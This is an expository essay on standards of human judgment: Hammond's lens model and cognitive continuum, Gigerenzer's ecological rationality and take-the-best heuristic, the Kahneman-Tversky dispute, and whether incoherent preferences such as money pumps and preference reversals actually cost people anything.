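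Since R_s is always below 1 for a real person, a researcher can often get more accurate judgments by replacing the judge with the weighted sum that describes his or her judgments. The formula applies the judge's knowledge consistently, and its expected achievement is G × R_e. Karelaia and Hogarth put this at 0.64 on average, compared with 0.55 for the judges. They caution that the proper test is on new cases. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, also found that such formulas outperform the judges they describe, especially when the fact to be judged was objective.

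### Intuition, analysis and what lies between

Even if a formula beats the person it imitates, Hammond did not think people should always reason as much like a formula as they can. In his cognitive continuum theory, ways of thinking lie on a scale from intuition to analysis. Intuition is fast and mostly unconscious, and it works by something like averaging. Analysis is slow and deliberate, and it applies explicit principles suited to the problem. Most thinking mixes the two, which Hammond called quasi-rationality and did not consider a defect.

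Tasks lie on a matching scale. A task encourages intuition if people take in many overlapping cues at once, by eye, and have no known rule for combining them. It encourages analysis if it presents a few precisely measured cues, one at a time, and there is an accepted formula. Hammond predicted that people drift towards the kind of thinking a task encourages, stay with it if it succeeds, and shift if it fails. He also predicted that they are most accurate when their thinking matches the task.

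Analysis and intuition also make different kinds of errors. Brunswik had found that analysis produces many exact answers and an occasional huge error, while intuition produces few exact answers and few huge errors. If a restaurant bill comes to £58.40, someone who glances at it may guess £60. Someone who adds it up will usually get the exact total, but may misplace a decimal point and get £584.

The continuum from intuition to analysis is separate from the distinction between coherence and correspondence, since an intuitive answer can be coherent and a careful analysis can be inaccurate. But the way psychologists run experiments connects the two. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, point out that research on coherence usually compares people's intuitive answers with those of a formal model such as Bayes' rule. The model is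 the standard, so intuition can at best tie with it. The researcher also gives the model all the right information and runs it without mistakes, which nobody can count on in practice. A fair comparison needs people to do the analysis themselves, and it needs to judge both their intuitive and their analytical answers against an independent fact.

### The highway engineers

Hammond and his colleagues ran such a contest with 21 highway engineers, each of whom took part for about 20 hours. The engineers judged 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado for beauty, safety and traffic capacity. The researchers expected the beauty task to prompt intuition, the capacity task to prompt analysis, and the safety task to prompt a mixture of the two. The engineers did each task in three ways: by watching film strips of the roads, by looking at bar graphs of the roads' measurements, and by writing a formula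 with the help of a calculator.

For capacity, 11 of 20 engineers were more accurate with the film strips or the bar graphs than with their own formulas. The same was true of 11 of 21 engineers for safety and 3 of 21 for beauty. Analysis therefore did not always produce the most accurate judgments. But these counts are weaker evidence for intuition than they seem, because the formula was compared with two other methods. If the three methods were equally good, the formula would be the most accurate for about 7 engineers in 21. It was the most accurate for about 9 in capacity, 10 in safety and 18 in beauty. The engineers also wrote their formulas last, after judging the same roads twice, so practice may have helped.

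The errors followed Brunswik's pattern. Some engineers made mistakes in their formulas of a kind that nobody made when looking at a film of a road. One wanted to give the less important safety cues a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so those cues counted most. His achievement was 0.07, and his average error was 44 on a scale that he had meant to run from 0 to 32. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, which gave him an achievement of −0.57, the worst of the group. With that slip and a smaller one corrected, his achievement rose to 0.88, the best of the group.

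The evidence for Hammond's main prediction, that accuracy depends on matching one's thinking to the task, was mixed. Across the nine conditions, engineers tended to be less accurate when their thinking was further from what the task invited, with an average correlation of about −0.35. The prediction held for capacity, but the results were no better than chance for safety and the reverse of what Hammond expected for beauty. The 1984 report calls the overall relationship weak. The abstract of the 1987 journal article on the study, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition*, reports the relationship without calling it weak.

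The lens model explains the surprise about beauty. The standard of beauty was the combined rating of 91 citizens, which a weighted sum of features such as scenery and vegetation predicted almost perfectly. The engineers had never tried to calculate beauty and could think of no better formula than adding up the features, which happened to be the right form of rule. They used much the same rule when judging by eye, but less consistently than a written formula, which applies it with perfect control.

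The three tasks also differed in what counted as accurate. Only the safety task used actual events, drawn from seven years of accident records. In the capacity task, the right answer came from the official manual's procedure, and in the beauty task it was public opinion. The matching theory therefore did best where accuracy meant agreement with an accepted calculation, and was not supported where accuracy meant predicting accidents.

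### Error in public policy

The subtitle of Hammond's 1996 book on social policy, *Irreducible Uncertainty, Inevitable Error, Unavoidable Injustice*, summarizes its argument. Officials often have to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit a student or approve a benefits claim, from imperfect cues. They will sometimes say yes when they should say no, and sometimes the opposite, and the two kinds of mistake harm different people.

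Suppose 1,000 eligible and 1,000 ineligible people apply for a benefit, and the office scores each application. With one cut-off, it might wrongly refuse 200 people and wrongly pay 200. A stricter cut-off might reduce the wrongful payments to 75 but raise the wrongful refusals to about 400. Applying the same rule to every applicant does not remove this trade-off. Only a more accurate score can reduce both kinds of error at once, and some of both will remain where the uncertainty cannot be removed.

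Hammond was cautiously optimistic that policy makers could balance coherence with correspondence if they faced this openly. They would have to decide which errors they were more willing to make, instead of expecting consistent reasoning or good evidence to eliminate error.

Hammond combined the two standards in his work on the Denver police bullet. In 1974 the police department wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which its chief said would stop an attacker more reliably and ricochet less. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that these were outlawed dum-dum bullets and caused worse injuries. Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman noticed that politicians were arguing about ballistics and ballistics experts were arguing about policy. They asked the policy makers what a bullet should accomplish, and settled on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and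 the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three.

Hammond and Adelman gave the considerations equal weight and found a bullet that the experts had rated better than the existing one on both stopping power and injury. The police and the city council adopted it. The experts' ratings could be right or wrong about the bullets, so accuracy was the proper test of them. The weights expressed what the city wanted, and the formula applied the same weights to every bullet.

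Inconsistent judgment can also prolong a dispute after the parties have come to agree in principle. Brehmer paired people who used the cues in conflicting ways and had them work through a series of cases together. Their approaches grew more alike, but they kept disagreeing because each person applied the new approach inconsistently. Under the lens model, the judgments of two officials with identical policies and an R_s of 0.7 each would correlate at only 0.49.

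### Do people really add up cues?

The lens model equation describes judgment as a weighted sum, but people may not form judgments that way. Hammond was careful about this in 1955, but by 1964 he and his colleagues described clinicians' thinking as nearly identical to the statistical procedure. He later called his emphasis on that procedure a "sin of commission" and said that Brunswik's model did not require it.

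A weighted sum can predict people's judgments well without describing how they think. If the cues overlap, someone who looks at one good cue will give much the same answers as someone who weighs six. In a 2000 Brunswik Society newsletter, Mandeep Dhami reported that a rule using a single cue predicted English magistrates' bail decisions better than weighted sums did. This was early evidence for simple heuristics as a rival to the linear account.

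A magistrate who followed such a rule perfectly could still have an R_s below 1, because the rule is not a weighted sum. A low R_s may therefore reflect a different method rather than carelessness, and only a test with repeated cases can distinguish the two. Dhami repeated cases, and most magistrates contradicted themselves on some of them, though all reported high confidence in their decisions.

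### The choice of tasks

Brunswik insisted that psychologists should sample situations as carefully as they sample people, a principle he called representative design. A study of how well doctors diagnose an illness, for example, needs cases with the mix of symptoms that real patients have. If the experimenter removes the usual overlap between symptoms, or invents combinations that rarely occur, the doctors' accuracy in the experiment may reveal little about their accuracy at work. The same objection applies to experiments on coherence that use cleverly chosen problems.

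Hammond promoted this principle from his first paper to his last, but few researchers have followed it. In a 2004 review, Dhami, Ralph Hertwig and Ulrich Hoffrage found that most studies in Hammond's own tradition neither sampled real cases nor built artificial ones to resemble them. Hammond admitted that he had not always followed the principle himself, for fear of becoming "isolated and ostracized". The most common kind of lens model study records how people weigh the cues but does not include the fact to be judged. Researchers can therefore tell whether people agree with one another, but not whether they are accurate.

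In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the laboratory tasks were often unlike ordinary conditions. The cues did not overlap at all in 62% of them, while every field task had some overlap. Where the overlap was high, mean achievement was 0.61 in the field and 0.36 in the laboratory, although one of those groups contained only seven tasks. The overall mean of 0.56 therefore depends on which tasks researchers happened to study, and could be quite different for a representative sample of the judgments people make.

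## The ecological case: success in the environment is what counts

Hammond thought that people needed both coherence and correspondence. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer gives coherence a smaller role. He and his co-authors Peter Todd, Ralph Hertwig and Hal Arkes argue that a way of reasoning is good if it succeeds in the environment where people use it, and that coherence matters only when it contributes to that success. They call the match between a decision strategy and the structure of its environment "ecological rationality". In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) credits the idea to Herbert Simon, who compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors because understanding how people reason requires studying both.

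On this view, no strategy is rational everywhere. Someone who always buys the brand they recognise will do well if good products become famous, and badly if fame depends on advertising. Although the school cares about every kind of success, most of its tests measure accuracy, because a researcher can check whether someone picked the larger of two cities but not whether they picked the right holiday.

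### Four claims about coherence

Arkes and colleagues make four claims:

- There is little evidence that incoherence costs people anything, or that people fail to learn to avoid it where it does.
- Rules that serve people well can lead them to make incoherent choices.
- Full coherence is often out of reach, because checking for it takes too much computation or because people have conflicting goals.
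- In some environments coherence helps people to get something else they want, and there it is worth having.

The claim about costs rests on searches of the research literature. The claim about useful rules rests on the examples of a foraging animal and a polite dinner guest, and on an experiment that Gigerenzer and Hug published in 1992. The experimenters gave participants the rule that an employee who works on the weekend gets a day off during the week. Each of four cards stood for one employee, with one side showing whether the employee had worked on the weekend and the other showing whether he or she had got a day off. Two cards lay with the work side up, one showing that the employee had worked and the other that the employee had not. The other two lay with the day-off side up, one showing a day off and the other showing none. Participants had to pick only the cards that could reveal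 a violation.

The logically correct cards are the one that shows weekend work and the one that shows no day off. Of the participants who took the role of an employee, 75% picked them. Most of those who took the role of the employer picked the other two cards, which could expose someone who had taken a day off without earning it. Only 2% of the employees picked that pair. The employers were sensibly looking for people who might be cheating them, and it isn't clear that they were incoherent. If they took the rule to mean that only weekend workers get a day off, they picked the right cards.

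The argument from conflicting goals has a similar weakness. Arkes and colleagues describe a doctor named Merenstein, who explained the benefits and harms of a prostate cancer test to a patient. The patient declined the test and later died of the disease. His family sued, and a court found Merenstein's residency programme liable for a million dollars. Merenstein then began recommending the test to every man, though he thought this was worse for his patients. He could not both serve his patients and protect himself from lawsuits. But having to trade one goal for another is not incoherent, because a doctor who always made that trade at the same rate would be coherent.

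The computational argument is stronger than the arithmetic that Arkes and colleagues offer for it. They imagine someone who knows 150 people and holds 20 beliefs about each. Comparing these 3,000 beliefs in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 checks, or 4,498,500. The number of pairs grows quadratically, not exponentially as they write, so doubling the beliefs roughly quadruples the pairs. At one second per pair, the job would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the six years or more that they claim. The main difficulty is that some contradictions don't show up in pairs. "The butler or the gardener did it", "the butler did not" and "the gardener did not" contradict one another only when taken together, and the number of possible groups of beliefs does grow exponentially. Checking a large network of connected probabilities is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. People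 therefore have a good excuse for some incoherence, but anyone who notices a contradiction can still fix it.

Two cases show how coherence can be a useful tool. Males of one species of fish watch their rivals fight in pairs. If a fish sees A beat B and B beat C, it can infer that A would beat C, and so avoid attacking the strongest male. In court, an expert can describe the accuracy of a DNA test with conditional probabilities, or by saying how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source of the DNA. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but they led to different judgments when researchers gave rape case files to 27 judges, law professors and other jurists. With conditional probabilities, 13% correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source, compared with 68% when they saw the counts. Guilty verdicts fell from 45% with the probabilities to 32%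 with the counts. If experts describe the same evidence differently in different trials, defendants do not get equal treatment, so a court has good reason to insist on a consistent format.

Arkes and colleagues also want to change how psychologists do research. The usual method is to take a coherence rule, put it into a story about diseases or bank tellers, and call people irrational if their answers break it. They propose four steps instead:

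1. Identify the goal of a person or group.
2. Identify the strategies available for reaching it, which the school calls the "adaptive toolbox".
3. Identify the structure of the environment, such as how much the best cue outweighs the others.
4. Work out the conditions under which each strategy is likely to reach the goal better than its competitors.

### Take-the-best

The school's best-known strategy is a heuristic called take-the-best. It is a way of deciding which of two things is larger, safer or better from a list of cues. Todd and Gigerenzer describe tests of it on German cities, in which the task is to say which of two cities has more inhabitants. The cues are facts such as whether a city has a professional soccer team. The procedure is as follows:

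1. Rank the cues by validity, which is how often a cue points to the larger city when the two cities differ on it. If one city has a soccer team and the other does not in 50 pairs, and the city with the team is larger in 45 of them, the cue's validity is 90%.
2. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
3. If the cities differ on that cue, stop and choose the one it favours.
4. If they do not differ, move to the next cue. If the cues run out, guess.

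Rules of this kind are called "lexicographic" because they work the way a dictionary orders words. "Azure" comes before "babble" because of its first letter, whatever letters follow. Similarly, once a cue has decided between two cities, the person ignores all the cues below it, even if every one of them favours the other city.

Todd and Gigerenzer report a comparison of take-the-best with three other methods on 20 data sets, with an average of 7.7 cues each. Multiple regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that best fits the data. Dawes's rule counts the cues for and against each option without weighting them. The Minimalist is take-the-best with the cues used in random order. The researchers tested each method on the data they used to set it up and on new cases.

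| Method | Cues used | Correct on the original data | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was more accurate on the original data, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases while using less than a third of the information. Accuracy on new cases matters more because those are the outcomes people need to predict. But the lead was only three percentage points, and Dawes's rule also beat regression on new cases while using every cue. Regression's problem therefore seems to be its weights, not the amount of information it uses. Some Bayesian methods, which require much more calculation, were slightly more accurate than the heuristics.

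### Why ignoring cues can help

Regression did worse on new cases because of overfitting. Any sample contains accidents as well as real patterns, and a method with many adjustable numbers can fit both. The accidents do not recur in new cases. Statisticians split the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If many people each learn from a different sample and then predict the same case, bias is how far their average prediction is from the best possible one. Variance is how much their predictions differ because their samples differed. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict from the cues. Ignoring a useful cue increases bias but reduces variance, because there is one fewer weight to estimate.

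Suppose a weak cue has a true weight of 0.2, the cue and the noise each have a variance of 1, and the cue does not overlap with the others. Leaving it out adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected squared error. Estimating its weight from n past cases adds roughly 1/n instead. With 10 cases this is 0.1, so it is better to ignore the cue. With 100 cases it is 0.01, so it is better to use it. The two errors are equal at 25 cases. The cue is equally informative at every sample size, so whether a person should use it depends only on how many cases they have.

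Some environments also make the lower-ranked cues unnecessary. Suppose four yes-or-no cues have true weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the top cue scores 8, and a city with all the others scores 7. Each cue outweighs all the lower ones combined, so take-the-best and the weighted sum choose the same city. Weights like these are called noncompensatory.

Two other conditions have the same effect. One is dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue and better on at least one. The other is cumulative dominance, where one option is never behind, and is ahead at least once, in a running total that counts the cues equally and adds them from heaviest to lightest. According to Arkes and colleagues, Özgür Şimşek examined 51 environments in 2013 and found that at least one of the three conditions held in 90% to 97% of comparisons.

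This explains why people who use a lexicographic rule lose so little by ignoring most of the cues. It does not show that they gain anything, because in these comparisons a weighted sum with the right weights leads to the same choice. The rule can do better only when the sample is too small to estimate the weights accurately.

Gigerenzer says that critics first thought such results were impossible, then said that heuristics would still lose to complex machine-learning methods. He and his colleagues compared heuristics with support vector machines and with random forests, which combine many decision trees. They found data sets where the heuristics were at least as accurate. This shows that simple rules don't always lose, though they may still usually lose.

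None of this is yet an argument against coherence. If the order of the cues is fixed and all the facts are known, take-the-best ranks items the way a dictionary orders words, so its judgments are transitive. Of the four methods in the table, only the Minimalist can produce cycles, because it may use a different cue for each pair. It was also the least accurate.

### How a threshold creates a cycle

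A small change to a lexicographic rule, such as ignoring small differences on a cue, can make it intransitive. Ignoring them is natural because they often mean little. Suppose someone judges which of two towns has more people by choosing the one with more restaurants if the difference is more than 10, and otherwise the one with more railway stations.

| Town | Restaurants | Stations |
|---|---|---|
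| Alton | 100 | 1 |
| Barton | 92 | 2 |
| Carlton | 84 | 3 |

Barton and Alton differ by only 8 restaurants, so the person goes by stations and judges Barton larger. Carlton and Barton also differ by 8, so the person again goes by stations and judges Carlton larger than Barton. But Alton has 16 more restaurants than Carlton, so the person judges Alton larger than Carlton, and the three judgments form a cycle.

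A defender of coherence can reply that at least one of the three comparisons must be wrong. Alton cannot have a larger population than Carlton if Carlton's is larger than Barton's and Barton's is larger than Alton's. Whatever the true order of the towns, the person gets only one or two comparisons right. This argument works for any factual question. It doesn't apply in the same way if the person is choosing which town to live in, because those choices may have no correct answer.

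The cycle guarantees that at least one judgment is wrong, but breaking it doesn't guarantee a better answer, because the person may reverse a correct judgment. Only someone who can state degrees of confidence can be sure of improving. Suppose the person is certain of all three judgments. Their summed Brier score is 1 if two of them are right and 2 if only one is. Lowering their confidence in each to two-thirds would make them coherent and cut the score to 0.67 or 1, respectively. The accuracy theorem guarantees that some such repair exists, but it doesn't help someone who has to give a plain answer about which town is larger.

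The threshold rule can also be more accurate on average than a rule that never produces cycles. Suppose that half of all pairs of towns differ by 10 restaurants or fewer. In those pairs, the town with more restaurants is larger only 55% of the time, and the town with more stations is larger 70% of the time. In the other pairs, the town with more restaurants is larger 90% of the time. Someone who uses the threshold is then right in 80% of all pairs, even counting the mistakes that every cycle contains, compared with 72.5% for someone who always goes by restaurants.

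However, the threshold rule has outperformed only one coherent method in this example. Another would be to score each town by adding its number of restaurants to ten times its number of stations. Alton would then get 110, Barton 112 and Carlton 114, and rankings based on such scores can never form a cycle. This method might be at least as accurate as the threshold rule, but a person would have to look up every cue for every town and choose a sensible weight for the stations. The case for the threshold rule therefore depends on how much effort people can put in.

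### A tradeoff between accuracy and coherence

The philosopher David Thorstad develops this into a general argument in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. He argues that "bounded" agents, who have limited time, information and computing power, often have to choose between methods that would make them more coherent and methods that would make them more accurate.

In one of his examples, someone is buying a car with an automatic transmission. A shopper who strictly puts price before safety will buy the cheapest automatic even if a much safer one costs a few dollars more. Ignoring price differences below $1,000 is better, but it can lead to the same kind of cycle as the threshold for restaurants.

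He also considers a more cautious version of take-the-best. Instead of stopping at the first cue that distinguishes two cities, the person keeps going until one city is two cues ahead. Higher numbers in this table suggest a larger city:

| Cue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

C beats A on the first two cues, so the person stops and judges C larger. C leads B after the first cue, but B wins the next three and gets two ahead. B leads A after the second cue, but A then wins three in a row. The person therefore judges C larger than A, A larger than B, and B larger than C.

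Thorstad thinks this version is probably more accurate than take-the-best, because if the required lead is very large, the person just counts cues, which often works about as well as regression. But Todd and Gigerenzer's results give some reason to doubt this. Dawes's rule, which counts cues in this way, was right on 69% of new cases, compared with 71% for take-the-best. An intermediate version could still be more accurate than both, but someone would have to test it.

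Thorstad identifies two general sources of the tradeoff. One is the variety of strategies a person uses. No heuristic works everywhere, so having several helps, but two strategies may give different answers to the same question. Suppose a shopper carefully compares muesli and granola, chooses the muesli, and then buys it every week out of habit. The muesli boxes gradually shrink and the price goes up. Eventually the shopper compares the two again and switches to granola, although neither cereal has changed since the previous week. A shopper who bought the cereal with the best ingredients each week would be more consistent, but would keep buying the muesli even as it became worse value.

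The natural objection is that the first shopper has changed their mind, which is not incoherent. Thorstad replies that the shopper's tastes and evidence were the same in both weeks, and only the amount of thinking differed. The shopper example is less convincing than the examples with cycles, because buying from habit may not express a preference at all. A shopper who thought carefully every week would also avoid both problems, but would spend a lot of time choosing cereal.

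The other source of incoherence is complexity. A person who can use many kinds of information has to decide which to use on each occasion, and may look at different facts when comparing A with B than when comparing A with C. Thorstad suggests this is why psychologists find more incoherence in humans than in simpler animals.

This is consistent with the theorem that every incoherent set of probabilities has a more accurate coherent rival, because the theorem compares finished sets of beliefs, while Thorstad compares methods of forming them. The more accurate set exists, but a method that reliably produced coherent beliefs might be too slow, or might work by ignoring useful evidence. If he is right, "be as coherent as you can" is sometimes bad advice for people with limited time. His examples make this tradeoff plausible, but he does not measure how common or large it is.

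### The dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

Gigerenzer developed his position in a long argument with Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about whether the errors they had found were really errors. The best-known case is the Linda problem, in which participants read a description of a woman that suggests she is a feminist and not a bank teller. Most then say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which breaks the conjunction rule.

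In a talk at Stanford in 1990, Gigerenzer objected that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that many statisticians are frequentists, who apply probability only to repeated events, not to a single person such as Linda. The error largely disappears if researchers instead ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. This is important evidence about how to help people reason. But counting people also makes it easier to see that feminist bank tellers are a subset of bank tellers, so the result does not establish how participants understood "probable" in the original problem.

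He made a similar objection to the research on engineers and lawyers. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that they had drawn the personality sketches at random from a group with known proportions, but had invented the sketches. In 1988 Gigerenzer and his colleagues let participants draw descriptions from an urn themselves, and base-rate neglect largely disappeared.

Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan went further by letting people learn how useful a base rate was. People preferred whichever source had been more stable in training, the base rate or the other cue. In the first two experiments this gained them nothing, because both sources were equally accurate in the long run. In the third experiment, one source led to 10% more correct predictions than the other. When the base rate was the better source but the less stable one, people followed it 69% of the time. When the base rate was more stable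 but led to fewer correct predictions, they followed it only 26% of the time.

People therefore gave up stability to be more accurate, as the ecological view predicts. But they could do this without violating Bayes' rule, because someone who has learned that a base rate keeps shifting can coherently give it less weight, and has good reason to. So the results do not show that ignoring Bayes' rule makes anyone more successful.

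Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 in *On the reality of cognitive illusions*. They accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", meaning that he left no standard for criticising a judgment about a single case. Their example was a surgeon who tells patients she is 99% confident they will recover completely, but is right only 75% of the time when she says this. A patient who found out would be upset, and the surgeon would probably agree that something was wrong.

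Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, found that the two sides had partly misunderstood each other. Gigerenzer told him that he did not deny that single cases have standards. He objected that Kahneman and Tversky had assumed such standards without defending them. Vranas thought this objection was fair but that a defence was available. Even if a frequentist refuses to call confidence in a single event a probability, it is unreasonable to be highly confident both that it will rain tomorrow and that it will not.

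He also pointed to the betting arguments and to Joyce's accuracy theorem. These apply to any subject, including the Linda problem, so anyone who sees nothing wrong with breaking the conjunction rule has to explain where the arguments fail. Gigerenzer answered that one must justify a standard for each situation. Vranas replied that the arguments are general and that Gigerenzer had not identified a flaw in them.

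Vranas agreed that researchers need to check whether a calculation suits the problem. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to an accident at night says the cab was blue, and a court finds the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that the cab was blue. But the court tested the witness with equal numbers of blue and green cabs. A witness who knows that most cabs are green might be less willing to say "blue" on the street than in the test, in which case the 80% figure would be wrong for the accident. Vranas says this is a reason to apply Bayes' rule carefully, not to reject it.

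Vranas has the stronger argument on the main point. A person who really is more confident that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller can adjust those levels of confidence to be more accurate whatever Linda's job is. But the argument applies only to people who meant to state their confidence. If a participant thought the question was about which description made a better story, their answer was not a probability and could not have broken the rules of probability.

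### Judging the standards by their success

Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, try to answer the question of how to justify a standard of reasoning. They reject appeals to intuition, because people who defend their intuitions by showing that they fit with their other intuitions are arguing in a circle. Someone who trusts a voice in their head can defend the habit in the same way, if the voice tells them to trust it. Schurz and Hertwig propose to judge every method of reasoning by how well it predicts:

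cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

Ecological validity is the average score of the predictions a method produces, and applicability is the share of the intended questions for which it produces one. A method's success is the product of the two, so a method that scores 0.9 but answers only 40% of the questions has a success of 0.36, compared with 0.7 for a method that scores 0.7 and answers all of them. Deductive logic has a validity of 1, since true premises never lead to a false conclusion, but few everyday questions come with premises that are certain, so its success is low in most environments.

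The formula gives a score of zero to any question a method leaves unanswered, which is usually also the score for the worst possible error. A doctor who says "I don't know" would score no better than one who confidently gives the wrong diagnosis. That may be acceptable for comparing ways to predict the weather, but not for medicine.

Schurz and Hertwig define success as accuracy, not wealth or health, but they argue that accuracy helps with almost any goal because choosing well requires predicting which action will turn out best. This focus on accuracy brings them close to Hammond's original sense of correspondence. It also makes coherence harder to dismiss as a mere intuition, because the accuracy theorem defends the probability axioms by their consequences for accuracy, which is the kind of defence Schurz and Hertwig ask for.

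Gigerenzer now puts more weight on the difference between small and large worlds, which he takes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as a game of roulette, one knows every possible outcome. In a large world, such as the market for a new product, things can happen that nobody has thought of. Savage considered it "ridiculous" to apply his theory of coherent choice to large worlds. Gigerenzer argues that people need heuristics in a large world, because they cannot assign meaningful probabilities to the possible outcomes without a complete list of them. He adds that ecological rationality is "not truly at war" with logic and probability, since it includes the study of when Bayes' rule works.

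This is a good reason to doubt grand calculations about a new product, but coherence still applies in large worlds. A company can't list everything that might happen to its product, but it can still ask whether the product will sell 10,000 units in the first year. If a manager gives a probability of 70% that it will and 50% that it won't, a different pair of probabilities would get a better Brier score whatever happens in the market. A manager who follows a simple rule of thumb and gives no probabilities can't be inconsistent in this way, and we can judge the rule only by how well it works.

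## Whether incoherence costs people anything

Arkes and colleagues claim there is little evidence that incoherence costs people anything. This contradicts an argument that goes back to Condorcet in 1785. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader can keep charging them for swaps that return them to where they began.

### The money pump

Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a pear, and a pear to an apple. They start with an apple. A trader offers them a pear for the apple and one cent, and they accept because they prefer pears to apples. They then trade the pear and a cent for a banana, and the banana and a cent for an apple. They have an apple again, but three cents less. A hundred rounds would cost them $3. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives a version in which the first two trades are free and the person pays only for the last one.

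Gustafsson uses the money pump to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and the argument does not depend on anyone ever meeting such a trader. To lose money this way in real life, a person would have to meet a trader who knows their preferences and owns the right goods. They would also have to keep the same preferences throughout, consider each trade on its own, and fail to notice when they get the apple back.

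Not everyone has preferences that a trader could use in this way. Birnbaum (2021) gave 22 people a set of choices designed to produce cycles, repeating each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. Most people's answers fitted transitive preferences, but 7 people showed significant evidence of intransitive ones at least part of the time. The repetition matters because someone with transitive preferences can complete a cycle through an occasional slip, which a trader can't rely on.

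A different kind of incoherence, the preference reversal, is easier to produce. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets. One had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The other had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Many people chose to play the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

Arkes and colleagues show how a trader could exploit this. Suppose a woman prefers the safer of two lottery tickets, but says she would sell it for no less than $3 and the riskier one for no less than $5. She buys the riskier ticket for $5, swaps it for the safer one, and sells that for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket. But the trick works only if she will pay as much for a ticket as she would ask when selling it. If she would pay only $3 for the riskier ticket, she loses nothing.

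A reversal of this kind costs almost nothing unless a trader exploits it. Lichtenstein and Slovic's two bets are worth $3.86 and $3.85 on average, so a person who chooses the worse one loses about a cent.

### What the literature searches found

Arkes and colleagues searched a large research database for evidence that incoherence had left anyone worse off. Their search on money pumps and transitivity found 107 articles, none of which showed a person being continually exploited through intransitive choices. Their search on preference reversals found 1,036 articles, only four of which tested whether people who reversed their preferences lost money as a result.

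They found almost no evidence that people are worse off for being swayed by framing, where they change their choice because someone has reworded the options. They checked 11 articles from a keyword search, the relevant studies in a 1998 review, and 237 later articles that cited the review. Only some studies of negotiation measured anything like a harm, and their results were mixed. Negotiators who thought in terms of gains usually reached more settlements, but those who thought in terms of losses sometimes made more joint profit. Finally, they searched for studies of the rule that adding a third option should not reverse someone's preference between the first two. None of the 200 publications they found showed that breaking the rule left anyone worse off.

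One of the team then emailed a list of about 1,000 researchers to ask for examples the team had missed. The researchers suggested ten studies, but Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that 2004 study, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson found that people spread hypothetical bets in a way that broke the conjunction rule. Tversky and Kahneman had reported a similar result with real payoffs in 1983.

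Suppose, for example, that there is a 30% chance of rain and a 10% chance of rain with thunder, and a ticket on either one pays $1. Anyone who picks the thunder ticket over the rain ticket gives up 20 cents on average, even if no trader exploits the mistake. Arkes and colleagues accept that these two studies come closest to showing a cost, but object that neither tested whether the mistake would survive arbitrage, meaning trades that exploit it. That seems too strict, because picking the worse ticket even once lowers a person's expected winnings.

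Their main test for money pumps was also demanding, since someone who loses a few dollars through incoherence and then stops trading is not "continually exploited". A contributor to the forum thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping* suggests that pumps are rare because the victims eventually run out of money or learn to stop. The thread's example is the penny auction, in which people pay a fee for every bid. Many bidders do seem to leave after a while, but they may be losing money because they hate to waste what they have already spent, rather than because their preferences are cyclic.

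Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that incoherence may have costs despite the lack of evidence for them. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to test, or found none and been unable to publish the result. A literature search can also miss relevant studies because of the terms it uses. In 2009, Agarwal and colleagues found credit card users making choices that were worse than an available alternative in every respect, but a search for "money pump" would probably miss their study. It is unclear whether those people were incoherent or just didn't understand the terms of their cards.

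### The arbitrage experiments

In the four studies that did test for costs, the experimenters traded against people who reversed their preferences, and so took money from them. Arkes and colleagues summarise the results:

- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001), in *Rationality Spillovers*, started with a reversal rate of 33%. It halved after three rounds and fell below 5% after the ninth round of arbitrage.
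- Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, found that after three rounds of arbitrage, reversals had disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants.
- Chu and Chu (1990) saw the number of reversals drop from 39 to 5 after at most two trades. In a group with no limit on trades, it dropped from 55 to 1 after three.
- Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) found that arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39%, but did not make reversals any less frequent. They were already rare.

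Arkes and colleagues conclude that incoherence does little lasting harm because people quickly learn to avoid it when it costs them money. A defender of coherence can argue from the same data that incoherence is harmful, since it was costing people money and they changed their behavior as a result.

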